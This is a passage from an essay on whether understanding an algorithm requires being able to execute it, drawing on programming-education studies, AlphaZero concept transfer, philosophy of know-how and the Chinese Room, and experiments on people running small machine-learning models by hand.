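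These results are correlations, and perhaps better students take more notes. Xie, Nelson and Ko tested this in an experiment with 24 beginners (*An Explicit Strategy to Scaffold Novice Program Tracing*, 2018). They spent five to ten minutes teaching 13 of the beginners to follow a program line by line and keep a table with each variable's name and current value. When a value changed, the student crossed it out and wrote the new one beside it. The other 11 used their own methods.

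The students who learned the strategy averaged 30.0 out of 36, compared with 24.6 for the others. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, one-sided test). The researchers had also helped the first group apply the strategy to the first of the six problems, which may have raised that group's score a little. Among students who later reported their midterm grades, those who had learned the strategy averaged 91.5 and the others 84.5, but this difference was not significant. Because the strategy combined a table with a fixed order of work, the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the table alone.

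A table of names and values should be especially good at preventing the mix-ups that Crichton and colleagues found when people traced programs from memory, because each value stays next to its name.

Paper lets a person run the network's algorithm itself, which imagery does not seem to allow, but she still has to do one operation at a time.

### Does paper count as part of the mind?

Some philosophers would question whether tracing on paper differs fundamentally from executing in the head. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga and should count as part of his mind. If we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the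 head, they see no good reason to treat it differently when it happens outside.

They also use the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about a second. Players therefore turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit. On this view, turning the shape on the screen is part of their thinking. Cunningham and colleagues take a similar view of their students, treating student and paper as one system that works out the answer.

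Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski applied this idea to science in 2015. They hold that understanding something means being able to work out correctly what would happen if it were different. Scientists often can't do that unaided, so they use models, diagrams and equations. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski see these aids as part of the reasoning, which is how working with a model can give scientists new understanding. If they are right, a person who needs paper to work out what happens when a network loses one of its frequencies may understand the network as well as someone who can do it mentally.

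Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have objected that a tool can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it, like a pencil that a mathematician may need to do a proof. Robert Rupert, another critic, points out that human memory has characteristic patterns of learning and forgetting that a notebook lacks. Even by Clark and Chalmers' standards, a scrap of paper used once is a weak candidate for being part of someone's mind, since Otto's notebook counts partly because he always has it with him and trusts it without checking.

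We can decide which algorithm a person is running without settling this dispute. A student who crosses out 10 and writes 4 has taken the same step as a student who remembers that a is now 4. It matters more who performs the operations. A person working on paper performs them all herself, and the page only stores the results. If she types 50 and 90 into a laptop that runs the network, the laptop performs them. If the laptop counted as part of her mind, she would be executing the network's algorithm by pressing a key, and so would anyone else who had the program.

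The difference between working in one's head and working on paper is therefore less important than the difference between storing results and doing the steps. Paper still matters in practice, because someone who writes things down works more slowly and can't work without her notes, but is less likely to lose a value.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also learn from a system without running its algorithm. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and the program combines this with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas inside the network that were new to people and teach them to four grandmasters,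 all current or former world champions.

The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number in a layer of the network. For a given chess position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with others it had rejected. They then looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation a higher score at every step, with as many of the weights as possible equal to zero. For example, if the layer had only two numbers, with values (2, 3) for the preferred continuation and (4, 1) for the rejected one, the weights (0, 1) would give scores of 3 and 1.

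Most of the resulting concepts were of no use for teaching. The researchers first tested whether studying examples of a concept helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions of the same type. They kept only concepts for which they could find an earlier version that rarely agreed with the final one about the best move, which removed 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described those concepts at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

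Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
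| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Schut and colleagues print the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain they report, six percentage points, fits 7 of 16. Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, so White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. Without that small weakness, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two.

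The study was small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general, though the researchers think players at this level already do that. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but this error looks too small. There were eight gains, three ties and two losses. If each change was a whole number of puzzles, an average of 0.85 implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain might still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

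Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters were not executing AlphaZero's algorithm. AlphaZero searches a very large number of positions and evaluates each with thousands of internal values, which the grandmasters never saw. They studied its moves and then analysed new positions in their own way, one line of play at a time. An idea such as provoking a weakness before a sacrifice can improve that analysis by suggesting a move they would otherwise have ignored. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper. They wanted to teach the knowledge behind AlphaZero's play because its computing power cannot be transferred to a person.

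The grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, yet nobody had a full description of what they had learned. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. The rotation method is almost the opposite, since people can describe it exactly but can't run it in their heads without exceptional training. Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move while thinking aloud about a puzzle but then chose a different move. They had found the right idea, but without AlphaZero's search they had to judge for themselves whether it worked.

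## Does understanding an algorithm require being able to run it?

Nanda and colleagues could describe the rotation method, explain why it gives the right answer, and say why the network needs several circles. None of them could have run it in their heads, but it would be odd to say they didn't understand it. On the other hand, someone who could recite the four steps perfectly but had no idea how to use them to add 3 and 2 modulo 4 wouldn't seem to understand the method. The ability to run an algorithm therefore seems related to understanding it, but philosophers disagree about how closely.

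### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true, such as that bishops move diagonally, from knowing how to do something, which shows in what a person does. Ryle thought that a boy who made the right moves would know how to play chess even if he couldn't state the rules, and that a boy who could recite the rules but not make the right moves would not.

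Some later philosophers denied that even knowing how to do something requires being able to do it. In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a certain way is a way to ride one. A ski instructor can know how to do a stunt in this sense, and teach it well, without being able to do it herself.

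John Bengson and Marc Moffett use similar cases in *Know-How and Concept Possession* (2007). They also describe the reverse, a skater who is wrong about how to do a particular jump but has a neurological condition that makes her do it correctly whenever she tries. She is able to do the jump without knowing how it works.

In another of Bengson and Moffett's examples, a mathematician named Louis knows an algorithm for finding any digit of pi and can apply it. He can't find the 10⁴⁶th digit, because no human could do that much calculation. But it would be strange to conclude that he doesn't know how to find the digits of pi.

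Critics reply that the ski instructor only knows how the stunt is done, which is different from knowing how to do it. They may be right, but knowing how an algorithm is carried out seems to be most of what we mean by understanding it.

A more serious weakness of the comparison with skiing is that the instructor may lack only strength or balance, whereas running an algorithm in one's head is itself a mental task. Bengson and Moffett accept that some kinds of know-how require ability. For example, a person who can't add any numbers doesn't know how to add, and probably doesn't understand what addition is. Louis's inability is excusable because the digit is so far along. If he couldn't find even the first three digits, we would doubt that he understood his method.

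Ryle would have agreed, since he held that understanding a skilled performance takes some competence in performances of that kind. He also argued that no amount of factual knowledge can fully replace ability. Suppose a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can give him a rule by which it does, but he then has to see how the rule applies, and a second rule about applying the first would leave him with the same problem. At some point he has to be able to draw the conclusion himself. Similarly, a person who knows that step 2 of the rotation method multiplies two coordinates still has to be able to multiply, at least when the numbers are easy.

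In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program uses from knowing how its code carries out the algorithm, and from knowing what happened on a particular run. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had described some computations as opaque partly because they are too fast for people to follow. Creel objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people can understand it by examining it afterwards. If she is right, people don't need to keep up with a computation to understand it. Answering a question about a particular run may still require going through its intermediate results, but a computer can record them.

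### Consequences without calculation

Physicists have often described understanding in a way that does not require carrying out the calculation. Richard Feynman told his students that Paul Dirac said he understood an equation if he could work out what its solutions were like without solving it.

de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, turned this idea into a criterion. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. One of their examples is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. If someone heats a gas in a sealed container, the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. The criterion depends on context, because the theories that pass it vary with what scientists have learned and can change over time.

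The rotation method passes for anyone comfortable with circles. Such a person can see that replacing 50 + 90 with 51 + 89 leaves every candidate's score unchanged, because the scores depend only on the sum and the candidate. She can also see that replacing 50 + 90 with 51 + 90 moves every score up by one place, so 28 gets the score that 27 had. By repeating these replacements, she can conclude that the right answer wins by the same margin in all 12,769 sums, without calculating any of them. In the pizza version, which averages the two points, 51 + 89 would get slightly different scores from 50 + 90, because 51 and 89 are closer together than 50 and 90.

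These predictions are about the scores rather than the answers, so they test knowledge of the algorithm.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends explanations that predict a system's behaviour by a different method from the system's own. One such technique, LIME, approximates a complicated model's behaviour around a particular decision with a simple weighted sum of features. Critics object that this sum uses a different algorithm from the model and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher replies that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that misrepresent their subject, so understanding a system requires neither perfect accuracy nor a similar algorithm.

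Fleisher's argument seems right for understanding why a system made a decision. It is less convincing for understanding the algorithm, since ordinary addition predicts the addition network's answers too. The argument is more helpful for the four-step rotation method, which is an idealised account of what the network does. Someone who works through those steps on paper is not running the network exactly, but can still learn about it.

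Understanding still requires some ability. de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, says that understanding phenomena means being able to use a theory to predict how the system will behave. The physicist Werner Heisenberg gave a more modest account in 1927, writing that we understand a theory intuitively if we can see its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases. Both accounts require a person to be able to use what she knows, but not to carry out the system's behavior herself.

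### Which abilities does understanding need?

Alison Hills (2016) gives the most detailed answer in *Understanding Why*. She lists six things that someone who understands why something is true can do in the right circumstances. The table applies them to the network's answer of 27 to 50 + 90. The network gives this answer because 27 is the only candidate at the same position as the sum on every circle.

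| Ability | Applied to the rotation method | Does it require running the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow an account of the five circles | No |
| Explain in one's own words | Say why the right answer gets the full score | No |
| Infer the fact from the reason | Conclude that the network will choose 27 | No |
| Do the same in a similar case | Work out which wrong answers would come closest if the network had only one circle, with frequency 2 | A small calculation |
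| Give the reason when told the fact | Say why the network chose 27 | No |
| Do the same in a similar case | Suggest why a damaged network almost confuses 27 with 83 and 84 | A small calculation |

The two small calculations are easy enough to do mentally. On the circle with frequency 2, each number lies at twice its value, measured in 113ths of a turn. A number's neighbours are therefore the numbers that differ from it by an amount that, when doubled, is one away from a multiple of 113. Since 2 × 56 = 112 and 2 × 57 = 114, the neighbours of 27 are 27 + 56 = 83 and 27 + 57 = 84. Conversely, someone who knows that 83 and 84 come close can suggest that the damaged network is relying on frequency 2.

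The person doing this doesn't calculate any cosines or score any candidates, so she isn't running the network's algorithm. But she has to know what one of its steps does and work out the result for a new frequency. Someone who has only memorised the explanation will probably fail at this. These abilities are also useful to researchers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) regard showing how a behaviour might be changed as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations.

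Some philosophers think that the abilities on Hills's list follow automatically from knowing enough about the explanation, and that understanding is therefore just more knowledge. But whether the abilities are part of understanding or a result of it, none of them requires the person to run the full procedure.

### Can students explain code they can't trace?

Researchers in programming education have studied how these abilities are related, mostly using exams in which students trace code, explain it and write their own. Students can often use paper when they trace, so these studies don't measure mental execution directly. But if people can understand code they can't trace even on paper, they don't need to be able to run it in their heads to understand it.

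Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, analysed the exams of 38 students who had finished one semester of Java programming. In one tracing question, students had to give the result of a loop that added up the whole numbers from 0 to a limit, for limits of −1, 3 and 0. In the explaining questions, they had to say in plain English what a piece of code did, and they got more marks for a summary, such as "it adds up the numbers in the list", than for a description of each line.

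The researchers adjusted the marks for how well each student did on a general essay question and then compared the skills.

| Skills compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Tracing and writing | 0.56 |
| Tracing loops and writing | 0.63 |
| Tracing code without loops and writing | 0.30 |
| Explaining and writing | 0.56 |

The 0.30 did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Tracing loops and explaining together accounted for 46% of the variation in writing, compared with 39% for tracing loops alone. Most relevant for us, tracing loops accounted for about 30% of the variation in explaining, a correlation of about 0.55.

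A year later, *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*, by Lister, Fidge and Teague, reported on 146 students learning Python who had all done well on simpler questions. One function in the exam returned False if any number in a list was larger than the next, and True otherwise. A good explanation was that it checks whether the list is in order.

Of the students who had correctly traced at least two of the three loop and function questions, 78% explained this function well, compared with 33% of those who had correctly traced just one. The gap was similar or smaller for the other three explaining questions, and it was not statistically significant for one of them.

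But there were exceptions in both directions. Lister and colleagues set aside nine students who scored zero on either skill, so the table shows the other 137.

| | One or two good explanations | Three or four good explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three traces correct | 24 | 98 |
| One trace correct | 10 | 5 |

A third of the weak tracers explained most of the code well, and about a fifth of the good tracers didn't. Lister and colleagues wonder whether those five weak tracers guessed shrewdly, but they still reject a strict hierarchy in which students must learn to trace before they can explain. They think that most students first need minimal competence at tracing, and that the two skills then develop together.

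Both studies were too small to compare possible orders of learning. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, repeated the analysis with more than 600 students on a Python course. They looked at tracing, explaining and writing code, and at putting jumbled lines of code in order. For each of four exams, they fitted all 458 models in which each skill helped predict another or was predicted by another.

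The original hierarchy was not among the best-fitting models on any of the four exams. Among the 151 models that didn't use writing to predict anything else, it ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th. Some similar models were among the best, but no model was among the best on more than one exam. The skills were so strongly correlated that the data couldn't show which, if any, came first. Fowler and colleagues contrast this with algebra and calculus, where one skill is a prerequisite for the other and a single round of testing can show it.

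These correlations don't show that tracing is necessary for understanding. Students who study more or know Python better will tend to do well at both tasks even if neither skill depends on the other. Being able to explain code might also help with tracing, since a student who sees that a loop finds the largest number can give its output without following each iteration. Fowler and colleagues may have made this effect more likely by mainly using questions that gave the output and asked for a missing input. They chose this format because students had a computer and could have answered ordinary tracing questions by running the code.

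In the exams, Lister and colleagues told students to say what a function would be used for, not how it worked. In Marr's terms, a correct answer describes what the code computes and may leave out the algorithm. A student could recognise a check for sorted lists from its appearance and know little about its steps. These explanations are therefore weaker evidence of understanding an algorithm than the phrase "explain the code" suggests.

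*On Students' Usage of Tracing for Understanding Code* (2023) looks more closely at how tracing might help, using interviews in which beginners thought aloud while explaining pieces of code. Some struggling students explained the code correctly after the interviewer suggested tracing it. Others had already traced it, but with inputs that didn't reveal what it did, and they succeeded once the interviewer suggested better ones. A third group traced incorrectly because they misunderstood the programming language.

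This study was qualitative, and an interviewer's suggestion may help partly because it prompts the student to try again. But the study gives a plausible reason for the correlations. Working through a few well-chosen inputs is a good way for a beginner to find out what a procedure does. It doesn't follow that an expert needs to do this, or that anyone needs to trace long or difficult cases.

### Running a procedure without understanding it

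A pupil who does long division by rote shows that a person can run an algorithm without knowing why it works. The philosopher John Searle imagined a more extreme case in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English for answering strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is carrying out a computer program by hand but doesn't understand the conversation.

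Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper, and that perhaps the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The reply that Searle's critics have pressed most is that running the program might create a second mind in the man's head, which understands Chinese although the man has no access to it. Jack Copeland makes the related logical point that a person can lack an ability that some part of him has. For example, people's visual systems match the images from their two eyes by a process that people can't inspect. So the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't prove that nothing inside him understands it.

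Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter object that Searle asks his readers to imagine something impossible and then to trust their intuitions about it. A program that could hold a conversation would be far too large to memorise, so nobody has any experience of running one mentally.

These objections are important for Searle's argument about whether a computer could understand language, but they matter less for our question. According to the first two, something other than the man may understand Chinese, though the man himself does not. Understanding the program is also different from understanding Chinese. The man understands each rule well enough to follow it, because the rules are in English, but he has no idea why they lead to sensible answers.

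The same could happen with the addition network, whose program is small enough to describe. Suppose its inputs and outputs were unfamiliar signs instead of numerals, and someone with an impossibly good memory learned all its weights. If she were shown the signs for 50 and 90, she could do all the multiplications in her head and choose the sign for 27 without knowing that she was using circles, or even that she was adding.

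She might begin to notice patterns, especially after running many sums. But Nanda and colleagues also did this, and they didn't need to run anything in their heads.

### Checking every step of a proof

Mathematicians have the same problem with proofs. In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré asked whether checking that each step of a proof follows from the ones before is enough to understand it. He thought this would satisfy a few people, but that most would want to know why the steps come in that order and wouldn't feel they had understood the proof until they could see what the steps were for.

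A person can correctly check every step of a proof, or carry out every step of an algorithm, without understanding the overall plan. In the method for squaring 47, for example, each step is easy to check, but adding and subtracting 3 seems arbitrary until one knows the identity behind the method. Checking a proof differs somewhat from executing an algorithm, since the person reads steps that someone else has chosen.

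In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Nobody could check the whole proof by hand, but its plan is fairly simple. Suppose some maps need five colours, and consider one with the fewest regions. Appel and Haken showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list. For each arrangement, they used a computer to show that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. All smaller maps can be, because this is the smallest map that needs five. So this map can be coloured with four colours too, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five.

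The list had well over a thousand arrangements, and checking them took more than a thousand hours of computer time. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can read through and check it. Nobody could do this for the computer's part, so Tymoczko thought mathematicians had accepted the four-color theorem partly because of an experiment.

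Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability helps people to check whether something is a proof but isn't part of what makes it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that the experimental element was nothing new, since mathematicians who rely on a long calculation always assume that the person or machine that did it was reliable.

This dispute was mainly about whether people know that the theorem is true, which is different from understanding the proof. A reader can grasp the proof's plan in a few minutes without checking any arrangements. If she somehow checked them all by hand, she would have a better reason to trust the result, but she might be no closer to knowing why four colours are enough. Bradley Bassler (2006) distinguishes being able to check each step of a proof from being able to take in the proof as a whole. Running an algorithm on a full-sized input gives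 a person something like the ability to check each step.

### Small cases

Running an algorithm in full isn't necessary for understanding it, because people understand procedures far too long for anyone to run. It isn't sufficient either, because a person can follow every step without knowing why the steps work. But Ryle's argument, Hills's list and the studies of beginners all suggest that a person who understands an algorithm should be able to do something with it. The strongest claim the evidence supports is probably that running small or simplified cases is good evidence of understanding.

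The rotation method has a very small case that almost anyone can run mentally. With a modulus of 4 and one circle, the numbers lie a quarter of a turn apart, so every coordinate is 0, 1 or −1:

- 0 is at (1, 0)
- 1 is at (0, 1)
- 2 is at (−1, 0)
- 3 is at (0, −1)

To add 3 and 2, the person uses the angle-addition identities. The first coordinate of the sum is 0 × (−1) − (−1) × 0 = 0, and the second is (−1) × (−1) + 0 × 0 = 1. She then multiplies these coordinates by each candidate's coordinates and adds the products. The candidates 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 0, 1, 0 and −1, so she chooses candidate 1, which has the highest score. This is right because 3 + 2 = 5, which is 1 more than 4.

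These are the network's idealised steps, not ordinary addition, and the person has to remember only a few numbers at a time. If she can describe the full method but doesn't know how to begin this sum, she has probably just memorised the description.

But this case is too simple to show why the network uses several circles. The right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0, so one circle is enough to tell them apart. The beginners who chose unhelpful inputs had the same problem, and choosing a better example solves it.

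Suppose the person adds 9 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, which gives 4. On the ordinary clock face, the wrong answer 5 is one hour from 4, so it scores about 0.87, while 4 scores 1. She then imagines a second clock with frequency 5, on which each number lies at five times its usual hour. On this clock, 4 lies at 8 o'clock (20 − 12) and 5 lies at 1 o'clock (25 − 24). They are five hours apart, so 5 scores about −0.87. Over the two clocks, 5 totals 0 and the right answer totals 2. The best wrong answers are now 2 and 6, which each total 1. The second clock has increased the right answer's margin over the best wrong answer from about 0.13 to 1.

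In this example the person probably adds 9 and 7 in the ordinary way, so the example tests only whether she understands the scoring. The case with modulus 4 tests whether she understands how the coordinates combine. She couldn't learn from either example how close the best wrong answers score to the right one in the full network, and would need paper or a computer to work that out.

Failing a small case is usually stronger evidence that someone doesn't understand a method than passing is that they do. One failure may be a slip, but someone who keeps failing probably doesn't understand the method. Someone who passes may only have learned the steps by rote, like the pupil doing long division. Asking about a changed version of the procedure makes it harder to pass by rote.

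For example, we could ask her what would happen if she added 3 and 1 modulo 4 by averaging their points, as the pizza algorithm does, instead of multiplying their coordinates. The points are (0, −1) and (0, 1), so their average is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, where averaging gives no answer. Multiplying the coordinates gives (1, 0), the point for 0, which is correct. If she can work this out and explain the difference, that is good evidence that she understands both methods, even if she could never add 50 and 90 modulo 113 in her head with either.

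## How do people fare when they run a model by hand?

Researchers often call a model interpretable because a person could work through it herself. Their usual examples are decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions to reach an answer, and linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. They usually regard neural networks as uninterpretable. Several teams have tested these assumptions by giving people small models and asking them to work out the output.

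Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noticed that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and wanted interpretability for different reasons, such as trust, fairness or learning about causes. He proposed more specific definitions so that people could check such claims. Under one of them, a model is "simulatable" if a person given the input and the model's parameters can, in reasonable time, go through every calculation needed to produce the prediction. Of the four abilities, this is closest to tracing on paper, since the person has the parameters in front of her.

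Lipton pointed out that a model's size and the work needed for one prediction can be very different. For example, a decision tree with ten levels can contain 1,023 questions, but a person has to answer only ten of them per input. This makes the tree easy to run, even though it is hard to understand as a whole.

He accepted that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thought that human limits narrow the range to several orders of magnitude. That is precise enough to show that no type of model is automatically simulatable, since a linear model with thousands of inputs can take longer to work through than a small neural network. Running the addition network from its weights would take 26 days, which is too long on almost any view. The six hours for the idealised rotation method might be reasonable for a researcher, but not for someone who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan.

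### Can a person run a model that beats her?

Some AI safety researchers object that simulatability is the wrong test of whether people understand a model. For example, a strong game-playing program may use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and concentrates on the moves that have led to good results. Anyone who could do this in her head during a game would play as well as the program. Nobody plays that well, so the program isn't simulatable, although a programmer can learn how the search works in an afternoon. Lipton had similarly remarked that some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks.

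A simulatable model could still outperform people, since it might be a simple rule that nobody had thought of. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision tree from earlier research that uses three questions to judge whether a vehicle approaching a military checkpoint is a threat. The tree gave 60% fewer false alarms than soldiers did without it, and a soldier can easily run it mentally. The objection does hold for programs that are strong because they do so much calculation.

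Researchers have suggested distinguishing two kinds of simulatability. A model has decision simulatability if a person can follow its procedure to the same output for any input. It has theory simulatability if a person who has studied the algorithm for a few hours could then carry it out using only a pen and blank paper. Tree search meets this weaker standard because the person would know what to do at every step, even if choosing one move took her years. A table of a million weights doesn't meet it because she couldn't remember the table.

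Critics replied that a person with enough paper and time can run any program, so the difference must be how far a procedure can be compressed. This seems mostly right, but a procedure may have a short description that nobody has found. The addition network was just as compressible before Nanda and colleagues recovered its algorithm, but nobody could have run it then with only blank paper.

Another reply was that a person could memorise the training procedure instead of the weights and train the network again on paper. She would also need the training data and the random starting weights. She could write out the sums for the addition network herself, but different starting weights would probably give her different key frequencies. Even if she got exactly the same final weights, she would only have shown that she understood how to train the network.

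Large decision trees are a problem for the idea that some types of model are interpretable and others aren't. Nobody can remember thousands of questions in the right order, so a large tree fails the blank-paper test just as a large network does. Supporters of the test accepted this and said they had meant it as an informal check on whether someone would know how to proceed.

Anyone who remembers the five frequencies and can work out sines and cosines can carry out the rotation method. The simple induction rule is easy to carry out. In both cases, though, the person would be following the researchers' idealised version, so she would not get the network's exact logits.

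### A thousand people with worksheets

Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether ordinary people can run models by hand. They recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high school education, and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network in random order. Logistic regression is a linear model with an extra formula that turns the total into a probability. The neural network had only three neurons between its inputs and its output.

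The researchers trained the models on artificial data so participants couldn't use outside knowledge. The inputs were a few whole numbers, such as −218 and 147, and the output was yes or no. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and followed a path through it. For the other two models, they filled in worksheets that listed what to multiply and add. They could use a calculator, and the logistic regression worksheet included a suggestion to type the final formula into a search engine.

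After finding the output, each participant saw a slightly changed input and had to say what the model's answer would be. For the logistic regression and the network, they could see their earlier working, but the network's worksheet had no spaces for working through the new input. Half of the correct answers were yes, and the change altered the correct answer half the time. Guessing, or always repeating the earlier answer, would therefore be right about 50% of the time.

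The researchers analysed the 930 participants who passed a simple addition check and said that they had really tried.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Every result for single inputs was significantly better than chance except the network's 54%. Friedler and colleagues therefore concluded that people could simulate all three models, but could not predict how the network would respond to a change.

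Beating chance is a low standard for a yes-or-no question. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed at random, only about 54% of participants worked out the tree's original output, 27% the logistic regression's and 20% the network's, which fell to about 7% on the changed input. These estimates are rough, because a person can make a small arithmetic mistake and still get the right yes-or-no answer. But they suggest that most people couldn't reliably run even a three-neuron network when they had instructions for every step.

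The researchers also counted how many operations each model performed on an input, including looking up numbers. In one tree, an answer five questions deep took 17 operations and an answer ten questions deep took 32. People took longer as the count rose, both when running the models and when judging a changed input. Some spent more than half an hour running a network, perhaps because they feared losing their payment if they gave up.

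On both tasks, accuracy with the trees clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The researchers saw no clear trend for the other two models, whose counts varied less. They suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. But only the networks needed that many, so the difficulty may have come from something else about networks. If the limit is real, the rotation method is far beyond it, with about 2,300 operations.

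Some researchers use a model's size instead of testing people. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's definition of simulatability but applies it by limiting the models' structure. The results for trees give this approach some support, but they don't show where the limit should be.

### Did running a model help people predict it?

We can use the figures in the table to compare people who had run a model correctly with people who hadn't. We calculated the percentages below ourselves.

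| Model | Right on the changed input, among people right on the original | Right on the changed input, among people wrong on the original |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 83% | 59% |
| Logistic regression | 72% | 46% |
| Neural network | 61% | 43% |

For every model, people who had found the original output did better at predicting the effect of the change. Running a model correctly may teach people something about it, or these people may have been more careful or better at arithmetic. Everyone ran the model before judging the changed input, so the experiment can't show how well people would have predicted the effect without running the model first.

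People spent much less time on the changed input than on the original. Friedler and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were reasoning about the change instead of rerunning the whole model. That is plausible for the trees, where accuracy stayed at 77%. For the network, people may have given up and guessed, which would also have been quick and would explain why accuracy was close to chance.

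The models also differ in how much earlier work a person can reuse when one input changes. In a tree, the output stays the same unless the change alters the answer to a question on the path the person followed. Linear models are almost as convenient, because the person can adjust the old total. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, and the inputs are 10 and 30. The total is 5 − 6 = −1, so the model's output is no. If the first input rises to 14, the total rises by 4 × 0.5 = 2, to 1, and the output becomes yes. With five inputs, this shortcut replaces five multiplications with one.

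A person who understands logistic regression can skip the final formula. The probability is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is at least zero, so she only needs to check the total's sign. Someone who follows the worksheet without knowing this has to calculate an exponential to get the same answer.

Running a network with five inputs and three neurons takes 18 multiplications. If one input changes, a person has to update all three neurons and combine their outputs again, which takes up to six more. Each neuron replaces a negative total with zero, so a small change may have no effect on one neuron and switch another on. Participants had to check the totals to tell which would happen, and they had no spaces for their new results.

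Friedler and colleagues deliberately showed people the calculations without any higher-level explanation. Their participants were therefore much like the pupil who learned long division by rote. The experiment measured how well people trace and predict a network from its weights, but not how well they would do with an explanation of its algorithm.

### New concepts and extra lines

Explanations can also be hard to use, even when they are short and in plain language. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules like those a machine-learning system might produce. The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens, or the medicines that would suit them, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. One rule recommended dairy or vegetables in certain weather and moods.

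In three tasks, participants used the rules to choose a suitable recommendation, checked someone else's recommendation, and said whether changing one fact would alter whether a recommendation was suitable. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed data from 367, after removing those who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long breaks.

The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often the same condition appeared, and how many new concepts the rules introduced. They called each new concept a "cognitive chunk", but unlike the chunks in memory research, these were unfamiliar to the participants.

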